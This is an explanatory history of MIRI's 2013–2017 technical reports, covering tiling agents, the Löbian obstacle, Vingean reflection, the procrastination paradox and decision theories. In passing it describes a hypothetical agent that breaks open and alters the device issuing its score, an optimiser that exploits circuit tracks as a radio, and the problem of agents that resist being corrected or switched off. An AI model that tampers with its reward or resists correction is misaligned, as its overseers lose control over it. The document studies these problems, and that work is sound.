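# MIRI's technical reports, 2013 to 2017: from tiling agents to logical induction

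## What the reports were and how they were published

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of AI systems more capable than people. It issued thirty numbered technical reports between 2013 and 2016, along with drafts, notes and conference papers that continued into 2017. Most of them use mathematics or logic to study an idealised AI system, an "agent", that pursues a goal. They address questions an engineer would want to answer before building a very powerful agent: whether it can trust a smarter successor that it builds, how it should choose between actions, whether it will let people switch it off, and what probability it should give to a mathematical statement it has not yet proved or refuted.

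Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI (2024) recalls in a strategy update that the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue goals that are good for humanity. From 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, including a conference called the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the public research on the problem from 2000 to 2012 consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers.

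### The turn to mathematics in 2013

In April 2013, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) announced that MIRI would do less outreach and shift its research to "Friendly AI math". At the time, MIRI used "Friendly AI" to mean a stably self-improving AI with humane values. Doing less outreach was easier to justify than changing the research, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge had begun to speak publicly about the same risks and had more prestige than MIRI.

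The choice of mathematics needed more justification. MIRI classed an open problem as a math problem if somebody knew how to state it crisply, and as a philosophy problem if nobody yet did. Its example of a philosophy problem was how to extrapolate human values. Its example of a math problem was the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in logic that keeps a proof-based agent from fully trusting a successor that uses the same formal system. Good work on strategy and forecasting was hard to buy because few people could do it, and hard to spread in universities because it relied on assumptions that other researchers might not share. But a mathematician could work on a crisply stated problem without caring whether it mattered for AI. MIRI had a recent example in Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, who had commented on a draft of one of its results within hours of the draft appearing on the blog.

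MIRI's leaders had slightly different reasons. In an October 2013 conversation, published as a transcript (MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". He had little hope of handing safety results to a future project that had built its system without them. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, also expected technical work to attract very able people who would then think about strategy too, and to teach strategic lessons that nobody could learn without doing the work.

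Two outside researchers who were present, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, objected. Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also did not accept that safety had to be built in from the ground up, because he thought that the more technical safety work people did, the later in a system's development they could add it. Amodei doubted that a system would necessarily be dangerous because it contained a vision module produced by statistical learning whose inner workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He was "basically happy" to include a well-understood learning algorithm as long as it only informed the system's beliefs, but grew nervous when an opaque process could set policy, especially policy for how the system modified itself. Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and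 narrow AI algorithms", so he supported a ground-up design while expecting that others would probably get there sooner without one.

### From workshop to numbered report

Most of the early results came out of research workshops. A one-week trial workshop with four people in November 2012 produced the core of a paper on probabilistic logic, and MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. In April, twelve people spent three weeks trying as many problems as possible to see which ones they could make progress on. The other workshops lasted a week each, with eight to thirteen participants and a narrower focus. The September workshop covered decision theory, and those in July, November and December covered logic and self-reference. Thirty-five researchers took part over the year, of whom fifteen had PhDs and three were assistant professors or above.

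How quickly workshop results were published varied a lot. The December 2013 workshop led to seven short notes by the end of the year. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists them and refers readers to a post by Benya Fallenstein, one of the participants, for context and discussion. "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, took about two months of researcher time. Yudkowsky brought a draft to the April workshop, rewrote it heavily based on what happened there, and published it in June. This took enough time that MIRI tried another method for its next problem, in which Yudkowsky wrote down his thoughts in a Facebook group and Rob Bensinger and others turned them into blog posts. Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up a result of the July 2013 workshop straight away, but MIRI did not release it until 16 December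 2014, on the same day as two other reports (MIRI 2014).

MIRI usually announced a report in a short blog post with the title and the abstract or opening lines, and sometimes a link to a place for comments. The newsletter carried other research news. *Research Updates* (2014), for example, covers new hires, the next workshop and recent posts. Reports did not need approval from an outside referee, and this had a drawback. Looking back on 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that perhaps the most common complaint he heard from the top researchers MIRI wanted to work with was that its papers were not formal enough, or took more effort to follow than they were willing to make.

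The report numbers are a poor guide to the research. MIRI's publication list has nine numbered reports for 2013, eight for 2014, eleven for 2015, two for 2016 and none for 2017. No report is numbered 2013–5. Five of the numbered reports are about forecasting, strategy or history: Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013–1), a survey of responses to AI risk (2013–2), Katja Grace's study of progress in algorithms (2013–3), and her two historical case studies, of the Asilomar Conference and of the physicist Leó Szilárd (2015–9 and 2015–10). "Tiling Agents", which much of the later work builds on, has no number and is listed only as a "draft". "Logical Induction", the best-known result of 2016, has no number either, though its abridged version does (2016–2).

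MIRI's yearly counts of its technical papers differ from the numbering of its reports. In its review of 2014, MIRI counted ten papers for 2013 and fourteen for 2014, but only five of the ten and nine of the fourteen carry a number. Seven of the ten were the December notes, which MIRI called "uncommonly short", and one of the fourteen was a series of blog posts. MIRI held only one workshop in 2014, the year the count rose, because it wanted its staff to write up what they already had and to recruit. It also had more staff to write papers. Yudkowsky had been the only full-time researcher at the end of 2013, and Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined him in April 2014.

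### The agent foundations agenda

Recruiting ran into an awkward question. Academics who found the problem important wanted to know what the research agenda was and what their students could do about it, according to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). The answer came that December as report 2014–8, under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", which its authors later changed. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divide the problem into three parts:

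- **Highly reliable agent design** is about building an agent that pursues the goal it has, even in situations its programmers never imagined.
- **Error tolerance** is about an agent that cooperates when its programmers find a mistake in it and want to correct it.
- **Value specification** is about giving the agent a goal worth pursuing, when nobody can write out human intentions in full.

Highly reliable agent design takes up four of the agenda's six topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to reason about statements that logic settles but that one has not had time to work out) and Vingean reflection (how to reason about a successor too clever to predict). Soares and Fallenstein gave it this much space because it offered the most questions that people could start on immediately, not because it was the most important. They also wanted problems that few others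 were studying, that concerned alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to a future AI. They left out program verification, which they called "absolutely crucial", because a large community was already working on it.

The agenda has the most trouble meeting the requirement that a problem bear on alignment in particular. Soares and Fallenstein grant that some people see decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI theory, and that progress there might help anyone build an intelligent system, safe or not. They reply that someone could build a capable system without the theory, but would then have only intuition for judging whether it was aligned.

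Each topic has a supporting paper. Four of these are "Corrigibility" (2014–6), "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" (2014–7), "Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty" (2015–1) and "Vingean Reflection" (2015–2). "Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models" (2015–3) is about an agent that is part of the world it is learning about, and the difficulty of finding what its goal refers to in its own model of that world. "The Value Learning Problem" (2015–4) is about how a system could learn from examples what its operators want, and notice when the examples are ambiguous. The agenda, these six papers and an annotated bibliography by Soares (2015–5) have consecutive report numbers.

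Much of this work supposes an agent with unlimited computing power, which no real machine has. MIRI defended the choice by a comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was a hoax. But part of his argument was that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, and no move in chess does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by following every legal move and every reply to the end of the game, then working back from the finished positions, picking at each turn the best move for the player whose turn it is. No computer can build this whole tree of moves, so practical programs search part of it and estimate the rest. It took almost half a century to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion,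 but without the idea of the tree, a programmer could hardly explain what such programs were estimating.

MIRI's fullest version of the argument, a 2015 post by Soares called *MIRI's Approach*, replaces the chessboard with a computer the size of Jupiter and an order to make as much diamond as possible. Researchers know how to maximise a score by brute force. The machine treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis about where the score comes from, discards those that do not fit its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions that the remaining programs predict will score highest. But each hypothesis is a black box that outputs only predicted observations, so the machine cannot use it to count carbon atoms. If the device that issues the score is breakable, the highest-scoring plan is very likely to involve breaking it open and altering it. So nobody could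 write the diamond program even for the Jupiter-sized computer, and Soares concludes that some basic concepts are missing.

The comparison with chess is limited because Shannon started from exact rules and an exact definition of winning, and nothing similar exists for general intelligence. It is therefore an open question whether a practical system would approximate the ideals that MIRI studied. The chess example also does not show that theory has to come before practice. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that application has often come first, but argue that it should not when a mistake could kill people.

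### Where the reports went afterwards

According to MIRI's list, eight of the thirty numbered reports later appeared somewhere other than MIRI's own website. "Toward Idealized Decision Theory", shortened and retitled, and reports 2015–8 and 2015–11 appeared at the yearly conference on Artificial General Intelligence, a specialist meeting. An abridged version of 2015–7 appeared at LORI, a conference on logic and rationality. "Corrigibility" was a paper at an ethics workshop attached to AAAI, one of the large AI conferences. The agenda became a chapter in a Springer anthology in 2017, and "The Value Learning Problem" appeared at a workshop in 2016 and in a book in 2018. The only journal among the venues, *Physica Scripta*, published the survey of responses to AI risk, which is not mathematics. The list gives no later venue for the notes of December 2013.

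This is a thin record for a research programme, though the count makes it look somewhat worse than it was. An annotated bibliography and an introduction to Löb's theorem were unlikely candidates for a journal. More importantly, several papers that never had a number did better. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar published at a conference on interactive theorem proving in 2015, Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016, and Andrew Critch in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Only two of the twelve entries for 2016 have a number. By that year MIRI was mostly posting preprints and sending papers straight to conferences, which is probably why the numbering then stopped.

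### How the series ended

Report 2016–1, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Critch, belongs to a second agenda, which MIRI planned to pursue in parallel with agent foundations. MIRI retitled the older agenda to distinguish the two, according to a note added in July 2016 to its *Our new technical research agenda overview*. MIRI planned to use the machine-learning agenda to give more attention to error tolerance and value specification. In its review of 2015, MIRI (2016) reported less progress than expected on error tolerance, and value specification had been a low priority. It reported more progress than expected on logical uncertainty and modest progress on decision theory and Vingean reflection.

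Within a year MIRI had moved its main effort again, to what it later called an "engineering-heavy" set of directions. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes a good deal of programming in Haskell and a search for transparent alternatives to gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used to train neural networks. MIRI also continued its work on agent foundations. It decided to keep new research private by default, and Soares said he was no longer putting much time into writing papers.

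MIRI's later negative assessments of its research were not directed at these reports. In December 2020, MIRI scaled back the research directions it had begun in 2017. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) cited "less concrete progress than we expected", and Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed". The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, although MIRI did not try to expand it. The strategy update of January 2024 comes closer to judging the mathematics. In it, MIRI made policy and communications its priorities and wrote that the whole field, MIRI included, had made little progress on alignment relative to what the task required.

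In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. The stated reason was that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI's leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separately funded group under MIRI's sponsorship, but decided against both. MIRI did not withdraw any of the team's results.

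MIRI began numbering its reports again the same year, but the new reports were on a different subject. Report 2024–1, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, is about ways to verify international agreements on AI development, and Report 2025–1, by Peter Barnett and Scher, is about how AI governance might prevent human extinction.

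## Can an agent trust its successor? Tiling agents and Vingean reflection

An AI system that can rewrite its own code has to judge whether the new version will pursue the same goal. "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, studies that judgement in a very simple setting. The agent has a goal, G, and a formal system, T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve G. One possible action is to build a successor that chooses by the same rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent "tiling" if it approves successors that decide as it does and keep its goals, because the design then repeats across generations like tiles on a floor.

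MIRI's researchers chose proof because the risk of error accumulates over repeated rewrites. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky argued that testing each rewrite on sample problems leaves an independent chance of disaster each time. If that chance is one in a million, a million rewrites carry a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, however many rewrites there are, and a computer chip is orderly enough for proofs about code to hold. Yudkowsky did not expect proof to provide absolute safety, and thought it might suit only certain kinds of rewriting at certain stages of development.

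### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Write "T ⊢ φ" for "T proves the statement φ", and □φ for the same claim expressed as a statement inside T. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 applies to any formal system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. So if T proved the quoted statement for every φ, it would prove every φ, false ones included, and would be inconsistent. This is surprising, because the statement looks like a harmless claim that T's proofs are reliable, which one might expect T to prove.

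The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Arithmetic can encode statements about proofs, so for any φ there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → φ".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then it proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. It also proves □L, since it can check its own proof of L. So it proves φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, which gives T ⊢ (□L → □φ).
2. Now assume that T ⊢ (□φ → φ). Combined with step 1, this gives T ⊢ (□L → φ).
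3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
4. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

Suppose an agent A is considering building a successor B, and both use T. A can read B's design and prove that B will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b achieves G. To approve B, however, A must prove that the actions B takes will achieve G. To get from "B has a proof that b achieves G" to "b achieves G", A needs the statement □φ → φ, where φ is "b achieves G", for every action b that B might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only for actions that T already proves will achieve G.

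This is the Löbian obstacle. A could get past it by predicting and checking each of B's actions in advance, but then B could not be much cleverer than A. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule out this approach on the principle that an agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let T+1 be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true, and let T+2 add the same assumption about T+1. In a chain of three agents, A can use T+2, B can use T+1 and C can use T. A can then approve B, and B can approve C, but C cannot approve a copy of itself. Starting with a stronger system allows a longer chain, but the chain still ends after finitely many steps. This is true even if the first agent has an infinite stack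 of such assumptions, indexed by ordinal numbers, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

With each step down to a weaker system, the successor also loses the ability to prove some things that its parent could. In one well-known game, a player cuts heads off a hydra, a branching tree that grows new heads after each cut. The player eventually wins, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. The general statement becomes provable if one adds the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

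### Ways around the obstacle and what they cost

One idea is an endless sequence of theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each assumes that the next one's proofs are correct and none assumes this about itself. The simplest version fails. Adding one to every index turns any proof in T0 into a proof in T1, so T0 can prove that T1 proves whatever T0 proves. Since T0 also assumes that whatever T1 proves is true, it proves its own proofs correct, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

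Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by making the trust conditional. In their version, Tn trusts Tn+1 only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. T0 can check this for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers, so it can no longer shift its proofs along the sequence. If ZF is consistent, the condition never fails. But T0 proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent, which is an absurd thing for a reliable agent to believe.

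Report 2013–6, by Fallenstein, removes the false belief. It constructs an infinitely descending sequence of sound theories (theories that prove only true statements), each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is weaker than soundness, since a consistent theory can still prove false statements, but it is enough for a goal such as "this program never deletes the file". If a theory proved that statement and the program did delete the file at some step, the theory could also prove the deletion by following the program's steps, so it would be inconsistent.

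Parametric polymorphism, another remedy in the tiling paper, uses a single theory with an extra symbol k for an unspecified whole number. The theory assumes that if k is greater than zero and it proves φ, then φ is true with k−1 in place of k. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for k−1 steps. The theory is consistent because its axioms hold for every whole number k, so k can be as large as one likes. But it is hard to say what k would mean to a real agent, or why an agent should believe in it. Fallenstein also showed, in one of the December 2013 notes, that mathematical strength still declines under one formalization of the idea.

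Nik Weaver, a mathematician outside MIRI, responded in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He added to arithmetic a notion of "assertible" statements, governed by weaker logical rules than truth, so that a system can in effect verify its own soundness. For a machine that rewrites itself, one of his suggestions is that the new agent prove theorems for the old one but not act itself. In practice this could mean limiting which parts of its code the machine may change. That makes trust easier to justify but excludes the more thorough rewriting that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to understand.

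### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust is also a problem. Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button at some time. Each day it can press the button or leave the matter to the next day's version of itself, which has the same design. It might reason as follows:

- Tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later.
- If it presses the button, the goal is achieved. If it proves that someone will press the button later, the proof is trustworthy, so someone will.
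- The goal will be achieved in both cases, so it is safe to wait.

The agent can repeat this argument every day. Each day's version then relies on the next one to press the button, and none ever does. An endless chain of agents that trust each other without restriction would therefore be a mistake even if Löb's theorem allowed it.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found both difficulties in one model, where an agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of its environment. Some simple designs put off an important task forever, and others run into the Löbian obstacle.

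Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically help. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that can consult an idealised device for predicting programs, including programs that themselves use the device. A sequence of such agents may also never press the button, and a probabilistic logic developed by Paul Christiano fails in a similar way. Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference, so that waiting would eventually lead to a worse outcome. But not everyone would want an agent with such a goal, because it would have to regard a flourishing civilisation that lasts long enough and then dies as almost as good as one that lasts forever.

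### Vingean reflection and the HOL theorem prover

Report 2015–2, "Vingean Reflection", restated the problem of trusting an unpredictable successor without tying it to formal proof. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Vingean reflection* (2016) gives the example of Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know what moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win.

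According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares argued in the paper that theoretical models should include this kind of ignorance. In expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, the agent weighs the possible outcomes of each action by their probability and chooses the action with the best average outcome. This model makes no allowance for an agent that cannot work out what a cleverer successor would do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed the work on proof-based agents, which they considered the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor, though they conceded that real agents would probably not rely on proofs alone.

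Such an agent needs more than trust in its successor. The post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written after a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that trusts a copy of itself about future decisions but not about what to do right now. It also describes an agent that runs out of memory and starts writing in a notebook. Under most of the designs MIRI had considered, the agent could not trust what it had written.

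In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar built a form of trust between formal systems into working software. They used HOL4, an interactive theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL) that checks every step of a proof. They implemented the principle "if HOL proves φ, then φ" with the extra assumption that a "large cardinal" exists, which is an infinite set so big that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove there is one. This assumption let them construct a model of HOL inside HOL, meaning a collection of objects for which all of HOL's axioms are true. Whatever HOL proves is then true in the model, and their software also proves that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it.

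Here, a stronger system still verifies a weaker one. For a longer chain, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and used a technique called model polymorphism. Each successor proves that it is safe in any suitable model, rather than in one fixed model, and its parent applies that proof to a model one level below its own.

Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of a system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace any of its own code, including the code that checks replacements. It accepts a new version only with a proof that this version will not overwrite the file. If the new version can also replace itself, that proof has to cover replacements that nobody has written yet, so the system needs a reason to trust the new version's proofs. Model polymorphism provides that reason without fixing in advance how many replacements there may be. It requires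 a much stronger mathematical assumption than those of ordinary set theory. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the principle of trust but not an intelligent agent that uses it.

### Would a real system meet the obstacle?

The tiling paper improved MIRI's standing with some readers. One commenter on the announcement said that a year earlier MIRI had seemed to be stalling and spending its money on Harry Potter fan fiction and popular books. Others doubted that the problem mattered, since practical AI systems rely on heuristics and probabilities, and people make plans for their future selves without proving that their own reasoning is sound.

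The most persistent critic in the discussion said one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. The critic argued that with perhaps ten billion equally plausible models, work on any one was very unlikely to be relevant. The critic thought MIRI would reduce the risk more by teaching people to reason well and getting conscientious people into positions of influence, and that technical work could wait until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like.

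Yudkowsky agreed that the formalism was far from how a realistic AI would work, and that someone who could build a safe AI might solve the problem along the way. He defended the paper as a starting point, using the same comparison to chess that MIRI used for its wider agenda. The attempt had made it possible to say exactly what was still missing. The method relies on a proof staying valid as one learns more, whereas a probability can rise or fall. Yudkowsky said that a list of five important properties the tiling design lacked would by itself make the effort worthwhile.

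This is a good reason to do some work on the problem, but it leaves the critic's question about priorities open. The case for wanting more than test results is stronger. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution. The example shows how testing can mislead, but not that formal proof is the right substitute.

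Researchers still don't fully know how far the obstacle extends beyond formal proof. A version of Löb's theorem applies to reasoners with limited time and memory, so finite resources alone do not remove the obstacle. Researchers in economics, computer science and philosophy use logics of knowledge and belief to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences, and it offers two logics that avoid the problem.

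By contrast, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a procedure that revises its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. If the procedure trusts itself, an argument that a good argument exists should change its estimate even before it sees the good argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, but examining the idea properly would require a clearer picture of how such a procedure would work.

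The discussion also included a broader sense of self-modification, in which any agent that learns is constantly changing itself. This makes the subject relevant even to systems that would never edit their own code. A June 2026 post, "Angles of attack for continual learning safety", still links to the 2013 announcement.

### Trust without proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but did not show that probabilistic agents would tile. There were few later attempts to show this. An index called *tiling agents* lists two posts from 2018, including "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

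*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves some first results for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation it would face. A policy is a table with one action for each possible observation, and some actions rewrite other entries in the table. The paper examines when an agent would strictly prefer such an action.

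One version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole table at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is "fair", meaning that the agent's success depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. For every policy that includes self-rewriting, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. Fairness makes the two equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof takes only a few lines, but we learn little about trust from it, because the agent makes only one decision and never has to rely on a later one.

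UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but can keep an agent from coordinating its choices. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red one time, it will press red the other time too, and it would gain by rewriting itself to coordinate better. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that such problems do not arise.

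In their main theorem, the agent knows that its later action will follow from UDT 1.0, but not what that action will be. It still never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if five assumptions hold. One is that each rewrite changes only one entry in the table and doesn't force further rewrites. Another is that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good, by its own estimate, as the best available option really is. Demski and colleagues admit that this comes close to breaking the Vingean principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

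Using probability removes the difficulty that Löb's theorem caused, but the agent still has to judge decisions it cannot predict. The proof also needs an agent whose probabilities can refer to themselves, and a computer could not carry out the available theory of such agents. Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches".

Demski and colleagues hope to do better with logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Logical induction does not fit easily with UDT, because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, and an agent should not be bound by commitments it would have made based on them. They conjecture that further conditions on the agent's beliefs would allow a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

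## Choosing and shutting down: the decision theory and corrigibility reports

An agent that trusts its successors still needs a good way to choose between actions. The usual advice is to work out what would happen after each action and take the one with the best expected result. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015, first issued as report 2014–7), Soares and Fallenstein argue that nobody can yet say exactly what "would happen" means when the agent is a computer program.

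A program with fixed code in a world with fixed laws can produce only one output. If the code outputs "left", then a world in which the same code outputs "right" is logically impossible, like a world in which two and two make five. Yet the program has to compare those two worlds to choose between left and right. A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if the agent took an action that it may not take, and decision theories differ mainly in how they construct counterfactuals.

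### Why the two standard theories fall short

In evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges each action by how good the news would be if it learned that it will take that action. If the agent has a complete description of a deterministic world, every action but one has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on those actions are undefined. Randomness can give those actions positive probability, but the agent may still choose badly. Suppose it would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged its hardware. Taking that action would then be evidence of damage, so the agent might avoid it.

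Soares and Fallenstein also describe a way to extort money from such an agent. An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains this rule. An EDT agent pays because paying means there is no scandal, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. It therefore pays $100 million in 99.6% of cases. An agent that refuses loses only $0.6 million on average, from the scandals.

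Causal decision theory (CDT) avoids this mistake. The agent draws a graph of what causes what, cuts the arrows leading into its own action, sets the action directly and traces the effects. Paying has no effect on the scandal, so the agent refuses.

CDT goes wrong when something else depends on the same program as the agent. Suppose two identical CDT agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 instead of 2. The calculation holds the copy's action fixed while varying the agent's own, although the two actions cannot differ. Exact copies are rare, but the same problem arises whenever others can predict the agent fairly well, as programmers who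 know its code might.

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself would repair this flaw only in part. It would rewrite itself to cooperate before anyone copied it, because the rewrite would then cause both copies to cooperate, but after the copying it sees no reason to change. This leaves it exposed to a blackmailer who has already stolen its original code. The blackmailer threatens to cause $150 million of damage unless the agent pays $100 million, but only if the code shows that the agent would pay. An agent that would rewrite itself to refuse would therefore never face the threat. The CDT agent doesn't do this because it treats the blackmailer's prediction as independent of anything it does now. If it is sure that the threat is coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since it expects refusing to cost $50 million more than giving in.

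### Graphs and proofs

In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses a whole policy and treats that choice as fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever the algorithm runs. When it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it compares a world where both cooperate with a world where both defect. Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to formalize this idea.

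One attempt uses a causal graph with an extra node for the algorithm itself. Arrows run from this node to everything that depends on the algorithm's output, including the agent's action, its copy's action and a blackmailer's prediction. The agent sets the node to each policy in turn and follows the effects. The graph is hard to draw because it requires finding every copy of the algorithm in a world made of molecules, including copies in another programming language. Partial copies, such as an opponent that matches the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, are harder still.

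The other attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The agent has a description of its own program and a program that describes the world. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to each one, and adopts the first such policy it finds. In the case of the stolen code, the best outcome is to lose nothing. The agent can prove that refusing leads to this outcome, because the blackmailer's prediction depends on the same program, so it refuses. Nobody has to specify where the copies of the program are, because the proof accounts for them.

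This defines a good choice but is not a usable method, because no computer can always tell whether a proof exists. It also has an odd weakness against less able opponents. In one game, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A person who knows only that the agent is a superb predictor can write 9, and the agent will foresee this and write 1.

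### The $5 and $10 problem

A more basic fault comes from the logical meaning of "if". In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. An agent that can prove that it will not take some action can therefore prove anything about what would happen if it did.

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and receives whatever it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

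1. Suppose P has a proof. With a long enough search, the agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10.
3. The agent's formal system can follow this argument, so it proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.

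So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. Everything the system has proved is true, but the claim about the $10 is true only because the agent acts on it.

The search order in Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm prevents this when the agent evaluates its own choice. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed why in report 2014–4. If the agent could prove that it would not adopt some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome. It would then adopt the policy, contradicting the first proof.

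The fault returns when the algorithm evaluates a different program. For example, a program might always output "Low" and get 1, where "Med" would have earned 2 and "High" 3. Since the program provably never outputs "Med", there is a proof that "Med" leads to 3, and the algorithm may rate "Med" as the best choice. Using probabilities instead of proofs brings back the difficulty with EDT, because the agent has to condition on an event of probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory theory of such "logical counterfactuals" exists.

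### Functional decision theory

"Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings", a shorter paper that Soares and Fallenstein presented at AGI-15, covers the same two attempts. Later papers tried harder to persuade philosophers that the general approach was right. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should ask which output of its decision function would give the best result.

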